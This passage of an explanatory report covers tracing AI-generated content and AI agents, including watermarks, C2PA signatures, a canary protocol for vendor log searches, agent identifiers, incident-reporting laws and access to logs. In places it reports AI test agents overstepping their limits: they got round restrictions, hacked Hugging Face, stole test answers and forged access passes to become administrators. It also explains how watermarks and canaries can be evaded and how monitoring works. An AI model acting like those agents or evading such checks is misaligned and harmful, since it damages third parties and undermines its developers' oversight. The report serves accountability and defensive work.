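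Lingo agreed to pay $1 million over a different kind of false information. US carriers attach to each call a digitally signed statement of how well they know the caller. The highest level, A, means that the carrier can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo attached statements with genuine signatures but the wrong level, A, to 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls. It had not checked the number itself, and had relied on its 16-year relationship with Life and on Life's promise to check the numbers.

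Although Kramer was identified and admitted creating the calls, a jury acquitted him of all state charges in June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). His defence argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary (CBS News, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). That November a federal court ordered him to pay three voters $22,500. He told Insurance Journal (2025) that he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine.

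### Signed metadata

Pindrop had to infer the recording's origin from its sound. A company can make tracing easier by having its software record a file's origin when creating the file. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies.

Under C2PA, the software attaches a record of how it made the file and of any later edits made in compatible software. The record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The software then signs the record with a private key, and an accompanying certificate identifies the signer, usually the company behind the software or camera rather than the person using it. Anyone can check the signature and recalculate the hash, and the check fails if the contents or the record have changed since the signing.

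A copy can lose the record when someone takes a screenshot, records sound from a loudspeaker or uploads a file to a website that removes metadata. There is then nothing to check, and the copy looks like the many ordinary files that never had a record.

A C2PA record would not have reached New Hampshire's voters, because a phone call carries only sound. It might have survived in the audio file attached to emails the FCC later obtained, but investigators would still have had to check whether it was true. A valid signature proves who made a claim but not that the claim is correct, as Lingo's statements showed.

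### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a well-known design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023):

1. Before the model writes each word, the software combines a secret key with the preceding word and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into marked and unmarked words.
2. The software makes the marked words slightly more likely, and the model then chooses a word.
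3. To test a text later, somebody with the key repeats the division at every word and counts how many of the words are marked.

The division changes from one word to the next, so "pension" might be marked after "your" and unmarked after "the". Without the key, the divisions look random. (The software really works with tokens rather than whole words.)

Suppose the software marks a share γ of the vocabulary each time. In an ordinary text of T words, about γT would be marked by chance. If the detector finds g marked words, it calculates:

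z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The score z measures how far the count is above the expected number, in standard deviations. Suppose one of the pension adviser's emails has 200 words, the software marks half the vocabulary, and the detector counts 130 marked words. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Only about one in 75,000 texts without the watermark would have so many marked words.

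Short texts give much weaker evidence. In a 20-word text message with the same proportion of marked words, 13 out of 20, z is only 1.3. An unwatermarked message would score at least that high about 13% of the time. Editing also weakens the evidence. If somebody reworded the 200-word email and the count fell to 115, z would be 2.1, a score that about 2% of unwatermarked texts would reach.

The watermark is also weak in text that allows little variation, such as a bank's address or a standard legal phrase. Since the software adds the watermark while the model is running, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave it out.

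### SynthID

Google's SynthID is the best-known watermark in wide use, and covers images, audio, video and text. Its text version uses a different method from the one above. The model proposes several possible next words, which go through a knockout tournament. A secret key determines the words' scores in each round, and the model writes the winning word. A detector with the key can later check whether the words in a text have unusually high scores.

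Access to the detector depends on the medium. In May 2025 Google announced a web portal that checks all four media, initially for a limited group of testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. It added a check for images to its Gemini app that November and one for video in December, which let the public test both. Google has also published the software for the text version, but outsiders can't use it to find Google's own watermark because they don't have Google's keys.

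Less is known about how often SynthID is wrong. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri and colleagues, 2024), by Google's own researchers, contains the main published results for text. They measured how many watermarked texts the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of unwatermarked texts, and it caught more when the texts were longer and less predictable. Their trial with nearly 20 million Gemini responses tested whether users noticed a loss of quality, not how well the detector worked.

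Those results don't establish an error rate for the detector as people use it now, and no independent public measurement appears to exist. An investigator with a 60-word email should therefore ask Google how often its detector is wrong on texts of that length.

### What a mark can prove

A strong watermark result is good evidence that at least part of a text came from a system using a particular key. It doesn't prove that the sender generated the text, because people can copy marked text. Liu and colleagues also list forgery among the attacks that a watermark has to withstand. A valid C2PA signature is similarly good evidence of which company's software signed a file, unless someone has stolen the signing key.

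The absence of a mark proves very little, so investigators shouldn't conclude from it that a person wrote the text. The text may have come from a model without a watermark, or it may be too short or too heavily edited for a watermark to be detected. Investigators can still look for the patterns that models leave unintentionally.

Neither kind of mark normally identifies a user. If a company uses one watermark key for all its customers, the same mark appears in a teacher's essay and a fraudster's email. The company could give each account its own key, but it would have to test a suspicious text against every key. With a million accounts, the keys of about 13 innocent ones would by chance give a match as strong as the one in the 200-word example. Longer texts would reduce these false matches, but customers might reasonably object to having their writing traceable to them.

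A mark is more useful for deciding which company to ask. Watermark keys are secret, so a government usually has to ask each company to run its own detector. A company that finds its mark can then search its session logs for the text.

### The EU's marking duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the text, images, video and audio that their AI systems generate. FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains that the marks must be machine-readable, so that software can detect that the output is AI-generated or manipulated.

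The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Companies with older systems have until 2 December 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave them the extra four months. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes that the delay doesn't apply to the other transparency duties. Since 2 August, companies have therefore had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and users of AI systems have had to label deepfakes.

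On 10 June, the European Commission published the final version of a code on how to comply with the law (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts drew up the code (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026), and companies can choose whether to follow it. On 20 July, the Commission adopted separate guidelines on the law itself.

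The law should make it easier to establish that a model was involved, at least when the company behind it complies. But as FEDIL describes it, the law requires companies to make output detectable as AI-generated, which they could do without identifying the model or themselves. The county's investigators could therefore learn from a mark in the pension adviser's emails that an AI system wrote them, and still not know which company to call.

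## A proposed protocol for finding the account behind an agent

A watermark or a fingerprint may lead the county's investigators to a model or a company, but not to the customer running the fake pension adviser. Chocron and colleagues propose finding that customer's account with canaries. An investigator plants the canaries for the agent to read, and the vendor searches its logs for them. They tested their protocol for hosted models on synthetic conversations, archived web pages and hacking exercises, not in a real incident.

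### Five parties and four steps

The protocol involves five parties: the victim, the agent, the operator who holds the account, the vendor, and an authority. The authority is a police force, a platform's abuse team or another accountable body that acts for victims. It does all the work together with the vendor, and neither the operator nor the agent has to cooperate. There are four steps:

1. The authority works out what the agent reads, secretly picks a random set of canaries and puts them in that content.
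2. It notes when the agent read the content. It then sends the canaries to each vendor, with a narrow time window that allows for queues and slightly inaccurate clocks.
3. Each vendor checks the model inputs of every session that was active in the window.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions that match. It can warn or suspend the account holder itself, or return the candidates to the authority for further investigation.

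Planting canaries is easy if the agent accepts messages, as a chatbot or a telephone scammer does. Otherwise, the authority has to guess where the agent will go next. If an agent is working through a company's staff list, for example, investigators can prepare the inbox of the next employee on the list. They also need an alarm, such as one that goes off when the agent opens a particular file, so they know when it read the canaries. A wrong guess wastes effort but doesn't incriminate anyone, because the investigators have no time window to send to the vendor.

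### Why the signal has to travel into the model

Chocron and colleagues argue that a signal for identifying an account has to pass through the agent and into the model's input, so that the vendor can look it up in its records. This is the opposite direction from watermarks and fingerprints, which investigators look for in a model's output.

This argument is slightly too strong, because the vendor also records outputs. Investigators could send the vendor the pension adviser's words and ask which session produced them. This is their only option once an agent has gone, as with the one that probed the Canadian archive. But they can't control how distinctive those words are, and a fraudulent adviser might send the same opening line to 400 people in 400 separate sessions. If investigators plant a signal for the agent to read, they can choose one that other sessions are unlikely to contain, and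 they know when the agent read it.

### Exact strings and properties of meaning

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as an invented case number or filename. The vendor can find it with an ordinary text search, and a long random code will almost never appear in someone else's session by chance. A long enough sentence from the investigator's message would also work.

Exact strings can get lost before they reach the model, even if the operator isn't trying to hide. Speech recognition may transcribe a case number wrongly in a phone call, and many agents shorten long conversations by summarising the earlier messages. A semantic canary is a property of the content's meaning, style or structure, so it can survive such changes. In the messaging tests, the researchers used 30 writing habits, such as giving exact times, naming streets and citing authorities. The vendor runs a classifier for these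 habits on the session's text or on the model's internal activity.

Plenty of ordinary people name streets, so one habit proves very little. The protocol relies on combinations instead. The authority plants k properties, and a session matches if the vendor finds at least m of them. If K is the set of planted properties and F is the set that the vendor finds in a session, the rule is:

|F ∩ K| ≥ m

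If each habit appeared independently in 10% of ordinary sessions, a search for at least three of five habits would match 0.9% of those sessions, compared with 10% for a search for one habit. There are 142,506 ways to choose five habits from a list of 30, so an operator who knew the whole list still wouldn't know which five to expect.

The researchers also checked how often candidate properties occurred in 500 ordinary texts. They discarded the very rare ones, which might look suspicious, and the very common ones, which would hardly narrow the search.

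### From a scam conversation to an account

Suppose a retired teacher becomes suspicious of the pension adviser and lets the county's investigators take over her chat. They draw five habits at random: exact times, named places, cited authorities, rhetorical questions, and saying what something isn't before saying what it is. They also invent a case number. Between 2:02 and 2:15 p.m. they write messages such as, "I don't want a lump sum, I want a monthly payment. The woman at the Mill Street branch told me at 10:40 on Monday that I could have one. Was she wrong?"

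The investigators send the case number, the five habits and the time window to three vendors. None finds the case number, because the adviser's software had summarised the chat before passing it to the model. Two vendors don't find the habits either. The third is a small hosting company with 200 active sessions in the window. It finds four sessions that contain at least three of the habits. One contains all five, and the others contain three each.

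An employee compares the top candidate with the investigators' transcript and sees that they are the same conversation. The session belongs to an account in the name of a travel agency. The company suspends the account and preserves its records, which show that the adviser has also been talking to 11 other people. Investigators can now warn those people, but still don't know whether the travel agency is the fraudster or another victim.

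### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues recovered exact strings whenever the strings reached the model. The chance that a string on a web page reached the model depended on how the agent's software prepared the page. Simple text extraction kept nearly all strings of the visible kinds that survived best, and extraction by a language model kept each of those kinds more than 60% of the time. Investigators should therefore put a string in text that the agent needs for its task.

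The table shows the results for semantic canaries with five planted properties. The true-positive rates are for marked sessions, which contained the planted properties, and the false-positive rates are for unmarked ones.

| Setting | Test material | Properties required | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | Synthetic conversations of 12 messages | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
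| Web | Pages from a public web archive | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | An agent attempting 15 practice challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

A stricter rule reduces false matches but misses more real ones. When the researchers required all five properties on web pages, the false-positive rate fell from 10.6% to 2.0%, and the true-positive rate fell from 96.9% to 86.3%.

The messaging result is based on the most data, with about 180,000 unmarked conversations. But one small language model wrote all the conversations and also rewrote messages to add the habits. Real people's messages are messier, and an investigator might not express a habit the way the classifier learned to recognise.

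The other two results are less certain. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text in which to find the planted properties. The researchers didn't compare texts of equal length. The web test also scored single pages, whereas a real agent may read dozens in one session, and each additional page gives the properties another chance to occur naturally. For the hacking exercises, the researchers measured false matches on only 150 unmarked sessions.

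Operators who deliberately tried to avoid attribution reduced the true-positive rate, sometimes severely, although their agents often also became worse at their tasks.

### How many innocent sessions would match

A large vendor may have thousands of sessions in the window, so even a 1.5% false-positive rate can produce many wrong matches. If there are 10,000 sessions and only one belongs to the pension adviser, the search will wrongly match about 150 others. The right session will probably be among the matches, but a match picked at random would have less than a 1% chance of being the right one.

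In a stricter messaging test, the researchers planted nine properties and required six of them. The true-positive rate was 79.0% and the false-positive rate was 0.20%, which would give about 20 false candidates among 10,000 sessions. If an employee needs two minutes to compare each candidate with the transcript, checking 20 takes 40 minutes, compared with five hours for 150. But the stricter rule has a 21% chance of leaving the right session off the list. With a million sessions in the window, even this rule would produce about 2,000 false candidates.

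Investigators could plant a second set of properties later in the conversation and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the errors in the two searches are independent, the rates multiply:

| Rule | False candidates after one planting | Right session found | False candidates after two plantings | Right session found both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 150 | 96.4% | About 2 | 92.9% |
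| 6 of 9 | 20 | 79.0% | 0.04 | 62.4% |

Planting five properties twice therefore looks better than planting nine once, since it leaves fewer false candidates and is more likely to find the right session. But the errors probably aren't independent. A customer who habitually names streets and gives exact times may match both searches, especially if the two sets share some properties. If 20% of the 150 false candidates matched again because of such habits, 30 would remain instead of two. Investigators can reduce this problem by choosing different properties the second time, but a customer whose writing is generally fussy might still match both sets.

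If the agent starts a new session between the two plantings, the vendor has to compare accounts instead of sessions, which makes repeated false matches more likely for its largest customers. Under the three-of-five rule, a company with 500 innocent sessions in each window would almost certainly have at least one false match both times. The vendor would need to consider how many sessions each customer had before treating a repeated match as evidence.

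### What has to be in place

The protocol works only while the agent is still reading new material. On the German wiki, where agents were reading one another's messages in June, a moderator could have posted a random code with a good chance of getting it into the agents' logs. By the time researchers found the messages in August, it was too late to do this.

Chocron and colleagues assume, but do not test, that the vendor keeps logs for a limited time and searches them honestly. The vendor also needs a classifier for the planted properties. Training a new one during an incident could take too long, so vendors and authorities would probably have to agree on a list of properties in advance. Exact strings need much less preparation, which is a good reason to try them first.

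Investigators often won't know which vendor to ask. They could start by guessing the model, perhaps with the help of a decoy system, but several vendors may host the same open-weight model. Each vendor they ask may return more false candidates. Five vendors with 10,000 sessions each would produce about 750 of them under the three-of-five rule.

If no vendor finds a match, the agent may be using a model on private machines, but a vendor may also have missed the canaries, refused to search, or left the right records out of its search. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, a planted canary would have led to OpenAI's agents only if OpenAI had searched its internal test runs as well as its customers' sessions.

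A successful search may also end at a company that resells access to the model. The investigators would then have to ask that company to repeat the search in its own records, which is possible only if the company has kept them too.

The protocol requires vendors to verify who is asking, accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they accept and keep a record for auditors. They should also keep each request secret from the operator. These rules matter because someone could use the same method against innocent people. A government could plant an unusual phrase in an internal memo, then ask vendors which account had pasted the memo into a chatbot. The answer might identify a whistleblower or a journalist.

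The vendor runs the search itself, so the authority doesn't see unrelated conversations. But the vendor's software scans the sessions of everyone in the window, and its employees may have to read some of the matches. With the stricter messaging rule and 10,000 sessions, they might read about 20 strangers' conversations to find one fraudster. An independent auditor could check whether the suspected harm justified this.

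Chocron and colleagues want vendors to review requests before acting on them and to choose thresholds that suit the consequences of a false match. An employee should confirm that the session contains the conversation or attack in question before the vendor closes an account or gives a name to the police.

### Identifiers that are visible from the start

Investigators wouldn't need to plant anything if agents already carried reliable identification. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to an agent and its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes a separate identifier for each running copy of a system. It suggests that identifying the user may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's AI system interacts with critical infrastructure.

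Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this kind of identification to a car's licence plate, which lets an official find the owner without displaying the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary. Chan, Wei and colleagues add that an identifier could link an agent to any helper agents it creates, and could show that one agent had harmed several organisations. A canary alone doesn't do this, although the vendor's log might.

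*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines a national identity layer in China that is meant to preserve anonymity while letting an authorised body trace agents. The paper acknowledges that tracing an agent to a legal person may not identify who is responsible, since the registered person could be a front for somebody else. Similarly, an agent running on the dentist's stolen key could carry valid identification in the dentist's name.

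Signed web requests are closer to general use. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft standard for them. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the public key's address, and the website fetches the public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone holding the private key that matches the one published at that address.

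An OpenAI signature would have been better evidence than the "oai" tags on the requests to the US Education Department, because only someone with OpenAI's private key could have produced it. The department could have identified the company from its own records, even months later.

However, the draft standard makes signing optional, and Meunier and Major designed it for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. A signature doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. Someone who obtains a signed request may also be able to reuse the signature on the same website until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

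Few agents identified themselves reliably at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found only one, ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could check. For 21, the index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI.

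| | Canary protocol | Signed web requests | Identifier tied to a person or firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before the harm | Vendor logs and search tools | Published keys and agents that sign | Identity checks and a body that holds the names |
| What it can find | A session and an account | The web address that published the key | The registered person or firm |
| Use after the agent has left | Only if it had already read a canary and the logs remain | Yes, if the website kept the signed requests | Yes, if the victim recorded the identifier |
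| Agents it misses | Those using models on private machines or uncooperative vendors | Those that don't sign | Those without an identifier or with a stolen one |

Identifiers also reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could discourage whistleblowing, and that leaked records of an agent's activity could help attackers choose targets. The canary protocol doesn't require ordinary users to register or disclose their identity, but it may expose some of their conversations to the vendor's staff during a search.

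Identifiers become useful only when many agents carry them and many services recognise them, as Chan and colleagues note. Websites could encourage adoption by giving signed agents faster access, though a criminal could still send unsigned requests that look like a person's. Authorities can, by contrast, begin using canaries with a single vendor, and each vendor that joins extends the search to its own customers.

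## What the law makes developers record and hand over

A vendor can search for a canary only if it still has its session logs, and can share the result only if the law allows it. California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents without being asked. Hugging Face could have used such a report in July 2026, when it didn't know whose model had been in its systems. But the deadlines in these laws start only after the developer finds the incident, and by then the developer can usually name the model.

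### Three reporting regimes

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the original article, so older summaries of the law may be wrong.

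Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. A code of practice for these models, separate from the code on marking AI output, sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
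| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident", which in most cases means that somebody has already come to harm | The same definition | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to property; the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
| How soon | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
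| What it must contain | The date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Little more than the date and a summary | Under the code, the model involved, the chain of events, the harm and the response |
| Must the company keep session logs? | No | No | No general duty; signatories keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years |
| Can the authority demand logs? | Not under the reporting rule, but the attorney general can issue a subpoena | Not under the reporting rule; the attorney general enforces the law | The Commission can demand information it needs to check compliance |
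| Do models used only inside the company count? | Yes | Apparently, since the definition is the same | Unclear |

When the reporting deadline starts may matter more than whether it is 72 hours, as in New York, or 15 days, as in California. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), New York's deadline also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California's applies only once one definitely has. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* instead says that New York's 72 hours run from when the company determines that there was an incident, which can take weeks. If reasonable belief is enough, the authority could find out while the company is still investigating.

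California's reporting rule, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, doesn't require the developer to list network addresses, account names or stolen credentials. Another victim would need these to search its own records, and two of them helped to connect OpenAI with Hugging Face. The EU code is better because a report must identify the model and its final version must include an analysis of the cause. But it doesn't require a list of technical traces that victims could search for either.

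A California report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's bill text exempts the report from public records requests, which protects trade secrets but keeps the report from other victims. The office can pass reports to the federal government, and its first yearly report to legislators is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York might not receive every report directly, because it can accept compliance with another set of rules even if those rules don't require a report to New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

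California's law clearly covers incidents inside a company (MultiState, 2025), and large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The EU position is less clear because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The code extends to a model's development, but it may not cover a prototype that the company never intends to sell, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

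Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request documents and information, examine a model directly, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In New York, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

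The Commission can request information to check whether a developer complies with the Act. It could ask why OpenAI reported the wiki incident when it did, but would have more trouble using this power to find the customer behind a fake pension adviser. The Act's requirement to keep automatic logs for at least six months applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

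The law may not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face incident, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, wrote the paper shortly after OpenAI's first disclosure. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident that has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody reported harm of that kind at Hugging Face.

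The fourth category has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
3. The way it does so "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena think the first two elements are arguable. The agents got round their restrictions, but they may just have been using every available means to solve the task, and it wasn't yet public whether they had tried to hide this. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They consider the third the hardest to meet, because stealing test answers is far removed from mass death or a billion dollars in damage.

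The case for mandatory reporting is stronger than it was in July. OpenAI's August report describes agents on a second prototype forging access passes to make themselves administrators. Forging a pass is deceptive in the ordinary sense, whatever the agent's reasoning. OpenAI had not designed this test to elicit such behavior either.

One could also reasonably argue that the third element was met. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers mass harm from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading its developer's control. The agents at OpenAI did both, on a small scale. The law requires evidence of increased risk, not proof that a catastrophe nearly happened, and an unplanned attack on a real company seems to meet that standard. A court could still decide that the harm was too small to be much evidence of catastrophic risk. A cautious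 company would have filed a report, since it requires so little information, but OpenAI could have defended a decision not to.

Even if reporting was mandatory, a report filed at the deadline would have come too late to identify the attacker. The table applies both state deadlines to three moments when OpenAI learned something important. The New York column is hypothetical because the RAISE Act was not yet in force.

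| What OpenAI learned | New York's 72 hours | California's 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: one of its agents has been scanning the internal network | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: someone has gained administrator control of Artifactory | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: its agents are linked to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before any deadline in the last row. The EU code's five days would have ended on 25 July. A report about the June or early July events could have been more useful, because a 72-hour rule would have required it before 9 July, the date of the attack's first recovered action. On 16 July, when Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown AI agent, an official who remembered the report would have had a good reason to call OpenAI. But neither of the earlier events clearly met the legal definition.

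Arnold and Llerena want the definition to cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability and failures of safety measures, even if nobody has been harmed. They would allow more time to report many incidents, including ones like this. If a full report would interfere with stopping an incident, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later. The simple notice is more useful than the full report for identifying an attacker, and should be sent quickly in every case. It could give the model's name, the dates, the outside systems its agents may have reached and a telephone number.

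### Getting logs from a vendor

A reporting duty doesn't give investigators the logs. A developer can usually hand over records of its own tests at once, but before handing over records of a customer's agent, it has to consider the customer's privacy rights.

In the United States the main law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It is not settled how far it covers conversations with a model, but a careful vendor will probably assume that the Act applies. The Act allows a provider to give the government a customer's messages immediately if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury. An agent interfering with hospital equipment would qualify. The pension adviser probably wouldn't, since the retired teachers stand to lose only their money. The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so the vendor can refuse.

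The Act is less strict about sharing account records, such as a customer's name, with recipients other than governments. A vendor might therefore be able to tell the pension fund whose account was involved before it could tell the county police. The vendor's contract with the customer or another privacy law could prevent this.

If the vendor won't or can't volunteer the records, investigators can legally compel it to preserve them and hand them over. A government body can make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days with just a written request, and can renew the request for another 90. Investigators can use a subpoena to get basic account details, including payment information and connection times, but they normally need a warrant for the conversations themselves.

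A preservation request is the most useful tool on the first day, but investigators have to be able to describe the records they want. If they have only a canary and a time window, the vendor must search many innocent people's sessions to find the relevant one. US police have made similar requests to Google, asking who had searched for a particular address before an arson attack there. In 2023 Colorado's supreme court allowed prosecutors to use the results because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether the police had sufficient grounds for the search. Vendors could reasonably object that a canary search lacks sufficient grounds, especially if the time window is wide.

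Subpoenas can take weeks to arrive, as they did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, 30 days after OpenAI had publicly named itself, and California issued one on 30 September, 71 days after. These investigations concern whether OpenAI broke the law, so the delay may not harm them much. The subpoenas could not have helped anyone identify the model, because the states already knew which company to ask.

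Some business customers have zero-retention terms, under which the vendor doesn't store their inputs and outputs after answering a request. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons for wanting these terms, but a criminal might want them too. Neither a warrant nor a preservation request can recover a conversation that the vendor never stored. The vendor would still need some billing records, and these might show which accounts were busy during the incident. An agent that sends several requests a second for six hours should stand out more than one that sends an occasional message.

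A court can order a company to keep logs it would otherwise delete, as a US judge ordered OpenAI to do in May 2025 in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, and the obligation to keep new logs ended that September. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero-retention terms. A government could close this gap by requiring vendors to keep every conversation for a few weeks, but this would expose millions of people's private questions to theft and misuse to trace a small number of criminals. A narrower rule could require vendors to keep only the sessions that their own safety systems flag.

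Cross-border requests add further delay. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American companies must produce records they control even if they store them abroad, so US investigators can often get records from a US vendor's foreign servers. Foreign police have traditionally had to go through the US government, which can take months. Britain and Australia have agreements with the US that let them send orders for serious crimes directly to American companies.

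The EU's new rules on electronic evidence, due to apply from 18 August 2026, give a provider ten days to answer an order from another member state, or eight hours in an emergency. They cover foreign companies that serve EU customers, but it isn't clear that every AI vendor counts as a provider under them. China requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored there to foreign police, so investigators who trace an agent to DeepSeek's servers are unlikely to get the account holder's name during the attack.

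Governments can also share what developers have told them. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with it. They criticise some US state laws for limiting what states may share from developers' assessments of internal use. Under such limits, US federal officials might have to get information about a model in California from the Commission.

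### The US practices of October 2026

The most detailed instructions on keeping evidence are voluntary. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which lists ten practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The title uses "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order now tells US agencies to use that term for AI (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

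National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definition of an "SI control incident". In such an incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Another category covers near-misses, which might have included the message board that OpenAI's responders discovered in June.

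The Hugging Face intrusion fits this definition, but the espionage campaign that used Claude does not, because people directed it. A victim often can't tell at first whether people are directing an attack, because the actions look much the same either way. The definition is therefore more useful to the developer, which can read the agent's instructions, than to a government that has heard only from the victim.

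For investigators, the recommendations on evidence are the most valuable part:

- Operators should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are complete enough to reconstruct an agent's steps, its use of tools and its written reasoning.
- After an incident, they should preserve the model's weights, saved checkpoints, testing environment and network logs, along with actions that the controls blocked.
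- People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them.
- Operators should investigate similar agents in case they were also involved.
- Agents should have no access to the monitoring systems or logs.

A company that followed this advice could have answered many of the questions that took OpenAI weeks to answer. Preserving the model would also let investigators replay an incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. *National Law Review* warns that companies need to reconcile these measures with their privacy obligations and deletion schedules before an incident. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) also recommends keeping the messages agents send one another as evidence.

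The practices also recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and giving their responders timelines and transcripts. In July 2026, those notified would have included the Modal customer whose application the agents took over. Under the practices, companies should meet their existing legal duties to report to CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should also inform the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate. This is a sensible aim, but a company could take it to mean next week or next quarter. The same article mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

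TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the practices for concentrating on the companies that run the agents. The criticism is fair, although the article's author, an executive at the security firm Mitiga, has a commercial interest in selling protection to everyone else. He recommends that potential victims keep their own records of logins, access tokens and administrative changes somewhere an agent can't alter them. Victims should also keep these records for a long time, because developers' notifications can arrive late. Google, for example, took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

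The baseline for US federal agencies is that they should be able to search their logs for six months and retrieve them for a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). CISA warns that even complete logs may be useless in an incident if their timestamps are unreliable or if software has reduced them to summaries. Transluce told the Education Department about the agents 100 days after the requests of 17 June. If the department met the baseline, its staff could still have searched the original requests then.

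## Who can examine the evidence: two investigations and the gaps in government capacity

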